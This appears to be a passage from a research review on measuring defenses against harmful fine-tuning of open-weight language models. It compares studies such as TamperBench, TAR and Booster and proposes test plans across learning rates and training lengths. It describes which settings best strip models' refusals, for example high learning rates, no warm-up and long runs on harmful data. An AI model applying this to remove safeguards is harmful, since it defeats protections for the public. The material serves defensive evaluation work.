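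Batch size had a less regular effect. With the 100 examples, harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20 and was lower for smaller and larger batches. But when the researchers mixed a small share of the selected examples into 2,000 ordinary ones, smaller batches did more harm. Increasing the batch size is therefore a less reliable way to limit harm than lowering the learning rate.

A lower learning rate also reduced unsafe answers in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly examples by how far each pushed the weights in a harmful direction, then trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA for ten epochs on 1,000 examples from the riskiest group. Lowering the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵ cut the share of harmful prompts that received unsafe answers from 71.3% to 13.9%.

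That is a large reduction, but 10⁻⁵ is a very low learning rate for LoRA, and the paper doesn't report task accuracy at that rate, so the model may have learned little. Changing the data helped even more than changing the rate. When trained on the least risky group of examples at the higher learning rate, the model gave unsafe answers to only 2.6% of the prompts.

These results also complicate the idea that LoRA is safer than full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues found that LoRA reduced unsafe answers on Dolly to 3.7%, slightly below the rate for their best-tuned model. But when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their riskiest examples, 10.7% of answers were unsafe after full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 71.3% after LoRA at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The usual tenfold rule treats those two learning rates as equivalent, but it describes which rates work best for learning a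 task and can't predict how much safety a model will lose.

### Why early studies disagreed about epochs

Qi and colleagues found that training for more epochs did slightly less harm. For Llama-2, the share of answers given the worst grade was 16.1% after one epoch on Alpaca, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it fell from 31.8% to 27.3% and then 23.0%. Fraser and colleagues note that Lyu and colleagues (2024) instead found that harm generally increased with more epochs. In Fraser and colleagues' own runs on Alpaca and Dolly, harm either rose with more epochs or stayed at the higher level it had already reached.

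Kim and colleagues offer an explanation for the small effect that Qi's team found. They argue that at a high learning rate, such as 5 × 10⁻⁵, the model becomes harmful early in training and stays harmful however many epochs follow. When they lowered the rate, the share of unsafe answers fell from 15.6% to 8.6%, with similar or better MT-Bench scores. If they are right, studies that use different learning rates could easily disagree about how much the number of epochs matters.

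This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the Llama-2 result well. The 16.1% after one epoch matches the result of the run at 2 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 128, so the test probably used the lower of the two learning rates. The fall from 16.1% to 13.0% is a difference of about ten of 330 prompts and could be chance. The drop for GPT-3.5 Turbo is larger, but OpenAI ran that training and may have changed other settings.

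Random variation between runs makes small trends hard to interpret. When Fraser and colleagues trained a Llama model on Dolly for four epochs, its harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the random seed. With only one run at each training length, harmfulness could easily appear to fall even if the average across seeds is flat.

Epoch counts are also not directly comparable across these studies. Fraser's team used LoRA with a learning rate of only 2 × 10⁻⁵ and few steps per epoch, so their models were probably still changing after one epoch. Further training is likely to do much more harm to such a model than to one that has already lost most of its refusals.

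### Tuning the undefended baseline

Suppose a researcher tests the defense of adding safety examples to Dolly and compares it only with ordinary fine-tuning. By Kim and colleagues' numbers, the defense would appear to give a benefit of 11 percentage points (16.0% without it, 4.8% with it). But the undefended model reaches 4.6% at its best settings, so the first comparison credits the defense with an improvement that better settings would have given without it.

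The same mistake can make fine-tuning look more dangerous than it is. Sixteen percent is a fair estimate of the harm from fine-tuning on Dolly with one common recipe, but a model can learn from Dolly with less harm.

The baseline therefore needs tuning too, subject to a minimum accuracy on the customer's task. If a is that minimum, the benefit of a defense is

(lowest harmful score without the defense at accuracy a or better) − (lowest harmful score with the defense at accuracy a or better)

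A comparison should search the same range of settings for the baseline and the defense, since tuning only the baseline is unfair to the defense. Adding safety examples, for instance, might do better than 4.8% at a lower learning rate, and a provider could combine the two.

Choosing the setting with the lowest score also biases that score downward. Suppose twenty settings all have a true unsafe-answer rate of 5%. With 520 prompts, the lowest measured rate would average about 3.2% by chance alone. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the setting with one set of prompts and reporting its score on another. Kim and colleagues do not describe such a split, so their 4.6% may be slightly too low.

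*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It searches over ranks, sets of layers and numbers of epochs for both plain LoRA and Safe LoRA, and picks the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy for each. On two Llama models, Safe LoRA was safer but consistently less capable than plain LoRA. On Qwen-8B with a science dataset, Safe LoRA was markedly worse in both safety and accuracy. But the search did not include the learning rate, and choosing the most accurate checkpoint favors runs that learned more. A plain LoRA run with slightly lower accuracy might have been safer.

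### When a low learning rate counts as a defense

A low learning rate can be a safeguard if the provider sets it, because the customer then can't raise it. It needs no safety data or extra model, and it can preserve refusals when the model is fine-tuned on harmless data. Guan and colleagues suggest a conservative rate as a simple mitigation even for their unusually damaging examples.

The main drawback of a lower learning rate is likely to be lower accuracy. *DataRx* (2026) compared two learning rates on several tasks and found that the higher one generally gave better accuracy. Training for more epochs can make up some of the difference, but it costs money. Because many steps cancel each other out, a tenth of the learning rate can require well over ten times as many steps.

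Google and OpenAI both let customers change the learning rate multiplier and the number of epochs. A provider that relies on a low learning rate would have to cap both, because a long run at a low rate can still change the model a lot.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a provider's settings contribute to safety. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI in June 2025, they could choose the number of epochs, the random seed and a batch size of up to 32, but the interface did not specify the training method. Training on Dolly or Alpaca made the model less harmful, whereas the open models had become more harmful. The training log listed a safety evaluation, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added other protections. A hosted service can therefore keep harmless fine-tuning safe, but this result doesn't establish that the learning rate was responsible.

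A low learning rate also preserves whatever behavior the model starts with, including harmful behavior. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat first on their 100 selected examples and then on 2,000 medical questions. The model's final harmfulness score was 3.39 when the second stage used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.78 when it used 2 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.31 for a model that skipped the first stage. If a service lets customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, the provider has to check the model's safety after every job and limit the total training across jobs.

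The developer of an open-weight model can recommend a learning rate for fine-tuning but cannot enforce it. The recommendation belongs in the model's documentation because it could help well-meaning users avoid accidentally removing the model's refusals. It does not protect against someone who wants to remove them.

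## How fixed and omitted training settings favor a defense

Developers usually choose the attacks used to test their own defenses, so a paper can report every result accurately and still make a defense look stronger than it is. Developers have often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers found resistance to several hundred steps at best, according to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues. Mistakes like those behind the overturned TAR and RepNoise results explain part of that gap, but ordinary choices about training settings can also produce one.

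### Tuning the defense but not the attack

Let s(d, a) be the harmfulness of a model with defense settings d after an attack with settings a. A developer who tries several defense settings against one fixed attack a₀ and keeps the best will report

min over d of s(d, a₀)

Someone who downloads the weights gets the finished defense and can then search for the attack that works best on it. The best score the developer can really achieve is

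min over d of [ max over a of s(d, a) ]

If the fixed attack a₀ is among the attacks available to the downloader, the harm measured under a₀ can't exceed the harm from the worst available attack. Testing only a₀ can therefore make a defense look safer than it is, but not more dangerous.

It can also lead the developer to release the wrong version. Suppose a defense has two possible settings and an attacker can use two learning rates, with these harmfulness scores:

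| Defense setting | Attack at 10⁻⁵ | Attack at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A developer who tests only at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ will choose defense A and report 0.1, but an attacker will then reach 0.8 by using the other rate. Testing at both rates would have led the developer to choose defense B, which limits the attacker to 0.5.

Setting a₀ to the learning rate that most harms the undefended model ensures a strong attack on the baseline, but it can favor the defense, because a defense can change which learning rates work. TAR, for example, withstood higher rates but failed at a lower one. If the attack is well tuned for the undefended model but badly tuned for the defended one, some of the difference between their scores comes from the tuning.

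### Attack recipes inherited from earlier papers

Many papers reuse an existing attack. Zloczower and colleagues observe that evaluations of these defenses follow a pattern of one supervised fine-tuning run with a prescribed loss, optimizer, amount of data and range of settings. A common recipe makes results easier to compare, but if the recipe is mild, every paper that adopts it will overstate what its defense can do.

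*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports that most defenses applied before release were designed for attacks with LoRA or similar methods. The paper tested a full fine-tuning attack with three harmful datasets and three sets of test prompts. In all nine combinations, models defended with TAR complied with more harmful prompts than models given ordinary safety training. Vaccine did worse than ordinary training in eight combinations and tied in one. Booster did better in three, but by at most 3.2 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. The defenses may have had poor settings for the small model in the test, since TAR often did worse than ordinary training by more than 20 points. But the protection measured against LoRA didn't carry over to this attack.

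Even a benchmark built by outsiders can reuse a defense's own attack settings. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) adapted its four attacks from TAR's evaluation and ran them for 500 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, one of the rates in TAR's simulated attacks. As expected, TAR kept hazardous knowledge low under these attacks. It still came last of eleven models because the benchmark multiplies safety by general capability, and TAR had lost most of its capability.

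The training recipe also determines when the test stops. Dahlgren and Muhamed point out that most evaluations measure a model only before and after the attack. Such a test can't distinguish a model that fails at step 50 from one that lasts 400 steps, and a model that would have failed just after the test ended still scores well. Zloczower and colleagues describe a standard check for this problem from research on adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Researchers double the number of attack iterations and verify that the attack does not become more successful, because few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

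### A warm-up that only one method received

The schedule is easy to leave out of a comparison because it seems like a minor detail. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) shows unusually clearly how much it can matter, because it tests the effect of its own warm-up.

They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, such as "I cannot". Their defense, constrained fine-tuning, therefore limits how far training can change the probabilities of those tokens. It multiplies the gradient for each token in a training answer by

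weight = 2 / (1 + (p / p₀)^β)

where p is the probability the current model gives the token, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the constraint. At the start p equals p₀, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the model learns the token, the weight falls. If the probability has risen tenfold, the weight is 0.02 with β = 2, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, but 0.89 with β = 0.1, which they used for everything after the fifth. The first token had β = 0.5.

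The constraint has no effect on the first step, and a few large early steps could destroy the model's refusals before the constraint starts to work. The researchers therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. This warm-up was reasonable, but the ordinary fine-tuning runs in the main comparison were done without a warm-up.

An appendix gives the results for both methods with and without the warm-up. The table shows the percentage of 330 harmful prompts for which Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers received the worst grade. Before fine-tuning, this percentage was 1.5% or less.

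| Training data | Ordinary | Ordinary, warm-up | Constrained | Constrained, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum (summarizing conversations) | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| 100 examples that teach total obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |

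The main comparison is between ordinary fine-tuning without a warm-up and constrained fine-tuning with one. On Samsum, unsafe answers fall from 23.4% to 3.2%, but the warm-up accounts for nearly all of the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same warm-up reaches 3.8%, a difference of two prompts, and the constraint without the warm-up barely lowers the rate. On the database task, either the warm-up or the constraint alone is enough to keep unsafe answers low. The warm-up did not reduce task performance on either dataset.

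Even with a warm-up, 89.4% of answers were still unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, compared with 4.6% after constrained fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from the constraint. This holds for the harmful datasets, but on harmless tasks the constraint adds no measurable improvement once the baseline also has a warm-up.

Such a short warm-up can have a large effect because the damage happens early. Without it, ordinary fine-tuning on Samsum raised the rate of unsafe answers from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps, but only to 25.5% by the end of a run of more than 600 steps. The researchers suggest that the cause is a mismatch in how answers begin. Safety-trained models are likely to open with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help", while the training examples start directly with the answer. The gradients for the first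 few tokens are therefore very large, and the updates may also disrupt refusals.

The warm-up reduces the run's total learning rate by only about five full steps' worth, or less than 2%. Two runs could have the same peak learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, and almost the same limit on how far the weights can move, yet one could give six times as many unsafe answers as the other. If a paper listed those settings but omitted the warm-up, readers couldn't find the cause.

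### TamperBench's search for the strongest attack

To address unequal tuning, TamperBench searches for a separate attack on each model. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including several with published defenses. They used nine attacks: harmful and harmless versions of both full fine-tuning and LoRA, multilingual fine-tuning, three forms of jailbreak-tuning (backdoor, competing objectives and style modulation), and an attack on embeddings.

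For each combination of model and attack, an automated search ran 40 trials, using earlier results to choose later settings. It varied the learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ and the number of steps between 16 and 1,024, along with the schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank. Searching settings for the embedding attack would have taken too much computation, so it ran at one published setting. The other eight attacks required 6,720 trials across the 21 models.

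The search optimizes for a high StrongREJECT score, but its final result counts only if the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten choices per question, falls by no more than 10% from its value before the attack. Without this rule, the benchmark would reward attacks that severely damage the model's capabilities. For example, the harmful full fine-tuning run with the highest StrongREJECT score on Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy by about 41 percentage points.

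Every model, with or without a defense, scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under its most harmful attack, so none kept its refusals against a fine-tuner who could try several attacks and settings.

Safety training had no consistent effect on how well models resisted malicious attacks. After these attacks, post-trained Qwen3 models (those trained further after pretraining) were less harmful than the corresponding base models, with average harmfulness of 0.69 versus 0.72 at 8 billion parameters. Instruction-tuned Llama models were more harmful than their base models, averaging 0.76 versus 0.73 at 8 billion parameters and 0.74 versus 0.57 at 1 billion.

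The benchmark's history shows how much the attack recipe matters. An earlier version trained for at most 512 steps, using 64 examples for ordinary harmful fine-tuning and jailbreak-tuning data that was only 2% harmful. The current version trains for up to 1,024 steps on 1,350 examples, all of them harmful in the malicious attacks. In the earlier version, Triplet, a defense that groups the model's internal representations of harmful prompts together, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score after malicious attacks by 0.25. In a workshop abstract, Hossain and colleagues described it as often the most robust defense. In the current version, with the small trained grader, Triplet's average is 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. A difference in graders may explain some of that change, but Triplet's advantage now looks small.

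Triplet's earlier result also depended on which numbers you look at. Triplet had lowered the worst case by only 0.01. When the researchers allowed accuracy to fall by 20% instead of 10%, the Triplet model's harmfulness rose by a double-digit amount.

The published TAR model did much better on average in the current version, scoring 0.41 after malicious attacks. But its MMLU-Pro accuracy was only 18% before any attack, while the other published defenses kept at least 40%. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but accuracy rose only to 24% when a language model graded the answers. The utility constraint doesn't penalize this loss, because it compares the attacked model with the same defended model before the attack.

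The search did not vary the warm-up, which may also have favored TAR. A longer warm-up had made an unreliable attack on TAR's biology model reliable, so it might also raise TAR's average here. Forty trials over this many settings could also miss other successful attacks. TamperBench's scores are therefore closer to a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve than to the worst case.

### Seven defenses rebuilt from their papers

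TamperBench also includes new implementations of seven defenses that researchers can apply to a model of their choice. Hossain and colleagues checked that each implementation had some effect, mostly with tests like those in the original papers.

| Defense | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B | StrongREJECT score of 0.03, compared with 0.18 undefended |
| CTRL | LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.37, compared with 0.58 undefended |
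| TAR | Five attacks from TAR's paper on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.717 on average, compared with 0.760 undefended |
| CRL (the method behind Triplet) | Jailbreak prompts, no fine-tuning | 5% succeeded, compared with 15% undefended |
| T-Vaccine | Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B with 10% harmful data | Harmful score of 7, compared with about 15 in the original paper |
| SDD | Fine-tuning on 10, 50 or 100 examples | Resisted 10 examples; lost general ability with 50 and 100 |
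| RSN-Tune | Harmless fine-tuning | No improvement found |

RSN-Tune, which confines safety training to selected neurons, is meant only to preserve refusals during harmless fine-tuning. The researchers tested two implementations on that task, including the original code, and found no benefit from either. These results don't prove that the method never works.

TAR's improvement in this check was small, much less than the published TAR weights achieved in the main benchmark, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the attacks differed. Results for TAR also depend on which code the researchers used. The code released with T-Vaccine contains a version of TAR that simulates one step of plain gradient descent, whereas the original simulates 64 steps with AdamW. A paper that compared its own defense with the simplified version could easily make that defense look better than TAR.

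Two of the defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, severely damaged the Llama-3-8B models before any attack. CTRL rewrites training data to make it more predictable, and T-Vaccine is a version of Vaccine that disturbs only selected layers. Each lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 40% to 8%, roughly the level of guessing. CTRL's training data seems to be responsible for its drop, since ordinary training on the same data did similar damage. The T-Vaccine paper measured ability only after fine-tuning on a task, and by that measure the rebuilt T-Vaccine looked fine, with 91.2% accuracy on Llama-2-7B.

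A defense can also do badly because its settings are poor. SDD had little effect at the learning rate in its paper, 5 × 10⁻⁷, so Hossain and colleagues trained it at 2 × 10⁻⁵. They reduced CTRL's training from 50 epochs to 5 because the longer run made the model forget too much. Apart from such changes, they ran the defenses at the settings in the original papers. Defense developers could object that this reverses the usual unfairness by testing an untuned defense against a tuned attack.

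### The same defense against a weak and a strong attack

Hossain and colleagues answered that objection by tuning two of the defenses, Booster and the simplified version of TAR. They searched over 30 combinations of settings for each, including the learning rate, batch size and number of training examples.

The defenses were tuned against a deliberately weak attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Against this attack, tuning Booster's settings cut the StrongREJECT score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every tested version of the model scored 0.82 or higher.

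A paper that reported only the weak attack could truthfully say that tuning had removed seven-eighths of the harmfulness, but readers could not tell from that result that the protection disappears when the attacker trains for longer on more harmful data. At a batch size of 16, 64 steps cover 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful. In its longest runs, the full attack trains the model on 800 times as many harmful examples, counting repeats.

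The experiment doesn't separate the effect of longer training from that of more harmful data. Booster in particular tends to do better when harmful examples are rare. A test with 2% harmful data and 1,024 steps would help show which change made Booster fail.

Even the score of 0.07 may overstate the protection against weak attacks. The search tested every version of the defense against the same attack, the weak one that had worked best on the undefended model. This is the unequal tuning described earlier, and a different learning rate within the same limits might have done more harm to the tuned model. The search also compared versions only by their StrongREJECT scores, so it could favor settings that made the model less capable as well as settings that preserved refusals.

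### Judging a defense by the attack it was designed for

Supporters of these defenses can reply that the full attack, which uses only harmful data, is the wrong test. Zloczower and colleagues note that developers designed some of these methods for fine-tuning services. Customers of such a service may never be able to run anything like the full attack.

This is a good argument when the provider enforces limits on data and training. If a provider caps training at 64 steps and its filter reliably keeps harmful data to 2% or less, Booster's low score is useful evidence. That evidence would be stronger if the provider also searched for the most harmful attack within those limits.

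But 64 steps is very little training even for an honest customer. Many of the harmless runs in other experiments took hundreds or thousands of steps. A provider that allowed runs that long would need to test the defense at that length, even if it trusted its filter completely.

For open-weight models, a low score against a weak attack suggests that the model may keep its refusals when a well-meaning downloader briefly fine-tunes it on data that happens to contain a few harmful examples. The defense may also stop an attacker who gives up after one short attempt. But the score doesn't support a claim that the model resists malicious fine-tuning, because nobody can stop a downloader from training for 1,024 steps instead of 64.

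## Testing and reporting a defense across learning rates and training lengths

Doubling the number of attack iterations and checking whether the attack succeeds more often, a method from research on adversarial inputs, is a good starting point for testing a defense. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends this check along with plotting the attack's success against the number of iterations. The curve should eventually level off. These attacks alter an image slightly at each iteration, so iterations correspond roughly to fine-tuning steps.

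*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that running an attack for more iterations lowered the accuracy of an image classifier whose developers had reported 48.4% accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 iterations and to 10% with 250. Further iterations made no difference, but repeating the attack three times on each image lowered accuracy to 7%, and adding a different attack lowered it to 0%. When accuracy stops falling with more iterations, that therefore shows only that one attack has reached its limit. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports an evaluation that passed the check, with an increase from 100 to 200 iterations raising the attack's success rate by only 0.02%.

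A defended model's harmfulness may stay flat for hundreds of fine-tuning steps and then rise, as happened with TAR. Doubling the training length once, from 100 steps to 200, would miss such a failure, so it is safer to keep doubling until the run is at least ten times as long as the one that breaks the undefended model.

Harmfulness can also fall late in a run if the model becomes incoherent. An attacker would keep an earlier checkpoint, so the curve should show the highest harmfulness reached so far by any checkpoint that is still capable.

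The learning rate also affects how long a test needs to run. Carlini and colleagues note that the number of iterations an attack needs is generally inversely proportional to its step size. By that rule, a test at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ needs about ten times as many steps as one at 10⁻⁵. They also point out that most attack settings can be moved in one direction that always makes the attack stronger. The learning rate has no such direction, so testers have to try both higher and lower rates.

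### Three ways to summarize a run

Zloczower and colleagues plot harmfulness and capability against the amount of training and call the result a cost curve. Papers usually reduce such a curve to one number: the score at a fixed stopping point, the number of steps needed to pass a harmfulness threshold, or the area under the curve. Which number a paper chooses can change which defense looks better.

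Suppose two defenses have these harmfulness scores during the same attack:

| Step | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

If the test stops at step 300, A looks much safer. If it stops at step 500, B does.

Counting the steps until a defense fails avoids choosing a stopping point, but it requires choosing a threshold for failure, and that choice can reverse the ranking of two defenses. At a threshold of 0.25, defense A lasts about 330 steps and defense B about 150. At 0.5, A fails after about 380 steps and B does not fail during the test.

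The area under the curve uses every measurement, but it depends on when the test ends. Average harmfulness over the 500 steps is 0.25 for A and 0.30 for B, so A looks slightly safer even though its final model is twice as harmful. If both scores then stayed level until step 1,000, the averages over the full run would be 0.52 for A and 0.35 for B, and B would look safer.

A is the better choice for a provider that never trains beyond 300 steps, but B is better for open weights, because an attacker can train for 500 steps and use only the final model. The full curve supports both conclusions, so a paper should include it regardless of which summary it uses.

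An average step count can mislead when some runs never reach the threshold. Rosati and colleagues tested GradDiff, an unlearning method, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and report an average of 223 steps with a standard deviation of 248. Those figures are consistent with two runs that passed the threshold after about 80 steps and a third that hit the 510-step limit. An attacker could use either of the first two seeds, so 80 is a better estimate of the protection than 223. Reporting each seed separately, with "more than 510" for a run that never passed, would make this clear.

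### The tamper resistance integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed built TamperTest around an area. They test the model every 100 steps and multiply two scores:

TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the error rate on the WMDP biology questions, and capability is average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral adds up this product over an attack of T steps:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

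The published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358. An integral over 500 steps would be far larger, so they are probably averages per step.

| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (highest of eleven) | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defense | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR (lowest) | 0.145 |

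Latent adversarial training, which trains the model while disturbing its internal activations, beat the undefended model by only 0.005. Changing the batch size from eight to four moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, enough to put it below representation rerouting. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that the rankings are stable across attack settings, but they varied the batch size for only one model and never varied the learning rate. They also used only 100 questions per test, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

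TAR's average safety of 0.917 is also questionable, because it means the model answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. A model that lacked the knowledge would score near 25% by guessing, so TAR's model probably often failed to answer in the required format. Hossain and colleagues found the same fault in the published TAR model, which left out the requested letter in 22% of its answers on another test.

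The product of safety and capability is low for broken models like TAR's, but it also rises with the capability a model keeps after a successful attack. Suppose an attack leaves two models with a safety of 0.3, one with a capability of 0.7 and the other with 0.2. The first scores 0.21 and the second 0.06, although the first is far more useful to the attacker. The measure is especially unsuitable for defenses like CTRAP and SEAM, which are meant to make harmful training destroy the model's abilities. Reporting capability before the attack separately from capability during it would be better, with the first number used to show how much capability the defense itself removes.

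### Steps, tokens, examples and computation

The same attack can look longer or shorter depending on how a paper measures training length. In the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, for example, the number of steps tripled after the first epoch, but the number of distinct examples stayed at 9,000.

Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials of a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 64 harmful examples and another 70 with 3,000. The highest StrongREJECT score was about 0.63 with the smaller dataset and about 0.70 with the larger one, and the losses of capability were similar. A defense tested on a small dataset may therefore look somewhat stronger than it would against an attacker with more data.

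Steps are the natural unit for studying how the weights change, but a step count doesn't show the batch size. In Dahlgren and Muhamed's batch-size test, both runs took 500 steps, but one trained on 2,000 examples and the other on 4,000. A token count also reflects how long the examples are. Zloczower and colleagues count only the tokens in the answers, since the attack doesn't train on the prompts. They caution that the count varies between models because tokenizers split text differently.

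Computation is the closest measure of what an attack costs to run. It is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed times the size of the model, so each token takes about 2.7 times as much computation with eight billion parameters as with three billion. Unlike a step count, it also accounts for attacks that enlarge the model. A paper can plot its curves against steps, give the batch size and number of distinct examples, and report computation when it claims that an attack is expensive.

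### Checkpoints and separate short runs

It is tempting to train once for 3,000 steps and treat the checkpoint at step 1,000 as a 1,000-step attack. This doesn't work well if the learning rate declines over the run. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) gives the usual cosine schedule as

η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

where T is the planned length. If the rate declines to zero, then at t = T/2 it is still half its peak, whereas a run planned for T/2 steps would have finished its decline. Up to that point the longer run has also had a total learning rate about 64% higher (0.41 instead of 0.25 times the peak rate times T). The checkpoint has probably been able to move farther, but without the small final steps that usually help a model settle.

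Evidence from pretraining suggests that checkpoints taken partway through a long run are worse than models from runs planned to be that short. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) finds that the best result at any step count always comes from a cosine schedule of that length. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) compares checkpoints from long runs with separately tuned shorter runs and finds that the checkpoints are substantially worse at two model sizes. Both papers measure how well the model predicts text. If harmful fine-tuning behaves similarly, evaluating checkpoints from a long run underestimates what an attacker could do with a short, well-planned one.

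Instead of doing separate runs, researchers can save compute by keeping the learning rate constant and branching off whenever they need a finished model. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this method for pretraining. The developers copied the model partway through, lowered the rate to zero on the copy, and continued the main run unchanged. In a trial of 100,000 steps, lowering the rate over 20,000 steps was enough to give a lower final loss than a cosine schedule.

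Separate runs for attacks of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 steps take 4,400 steps in total. If each attack lowers the learning rate over its last fifth, the shared main run takes 2,400 steps and the branches take 880, which saves about a quarter. The saving is modest because the longest run accounts for most of the steps. *Survey of Optimizers* also points out that the best peak rate may depend on the planned length, so one main run may not suit every branch. Testers should therefore compare at least one branch with a separate run.

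### Equal numbers of trials

The highest score found in a search tends to rise with the number of trials. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for the expected highest score of n random trials:

expected highest score = sum over v of v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

Here V is the score of one trial, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of completed trials that scored v or lower. Suppose five attacks on a model produce harmfulness scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The expected highest score is 0.30 with one trial, 0.43 with two and 0.63 with five, so the same model appears about twice as harmful if the tester tries five attacks instead of one.

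The undefended baseline and the defended model need the same number of trials over the same range of settings, as in the 40-trial searches by Hossain and colleagues. Each new random seed counts as a trial. Extra trials for the baseline make the defense look better than it is, while extra trials for the defended model make it look worse.

Even when two models get the same number of trials, which one does better can depend on that number. Dodge and colleagues found that a simple text classifier had higher expected accuracy than a neural network with fewer than about ten trials, but the network did better with more. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a later analysis of their method, also describes the risk that small and large tuning budgets lead to opposite conclusions. A paper on defenses could plot the expected highest harmfulness against the number of trials for both models.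 The formula for this expected value assumes that the settings were chosen at random, so it doesn't apply directly to searches that use earlier results to choose later trials.

### A worked test plan

Suppose a developer wants to test a defense on an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, using a LoRA attack with harmful data. A full test could use:

- **Learning rates:** 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³
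- **Lengths:** 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 steps, each with its own schedule
- **Seeds:** three
- **Models:** the defended model and the undefended baseline

That makes 7 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 168 runs and 184,800 training steps.

The range of learning rates should run from one at which the model hardly learns the training data, even in the longest run, to one at which it loses most of its general ability. The developer has to confirm these limits on the defended and undefended models, because a defense can change which rates work. If the defended model's harmfulness is still rising toward either end of the range, the range is too narrow.

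Spacing both the learning rates and the training lengths by factors of about three produces runs that have different learning rates but about the same total when the rate is summed over steps. For example, 3,000 steps at 10⁻⁵, 1,000 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 300 steps at 10⁻⁴ all have a total of about 0.03. If the defense holds in the first run but fails in the last, the size of each step matters as well as the total.

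A provider would instead test the settings that it allows, with data like its customers', and compare the models at equal task accuracy.

Many research groups have the resources to run the full grid. Zloczower and colleagues ran 324,000 attack steps on defended and undefended models. Evaluation can add a lot of computation, though. In their study, 2,016 checkpoints produced about two million answers to harmful prompts for the grader to score.

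A developer can save most of the runs by working in stages:

| Stage | Runs | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| All seven rates at 3,000 steps, one seed, both models | 14 | 42,000 |
| Four remaining rates at the three shorter lengths, both models | 24 | 11,200 |
| Two more seeds for the three most harmful settings of each model | 12 | up to 36,000 |
| Most harmful rate for each model, at 6,000 steps | 2 | 12,000 |
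| Total | 52 | up to 101,200 |

Adding the same two 6,000-step runs to the full grid would bring it to 170 runs and 196,800 steps, so the staged plan needs less than a third of the runs and about half the training. Its main risk is that the first stage drops a learning rate too early, because a rate that ruins the model by step 3,000 may have produced a harmful and capable model at step 100. The developer should therefore drop a rate only if none of its checkpoints came close to being both harmful and capable, and should keep the rates on either side of the most harmful one.

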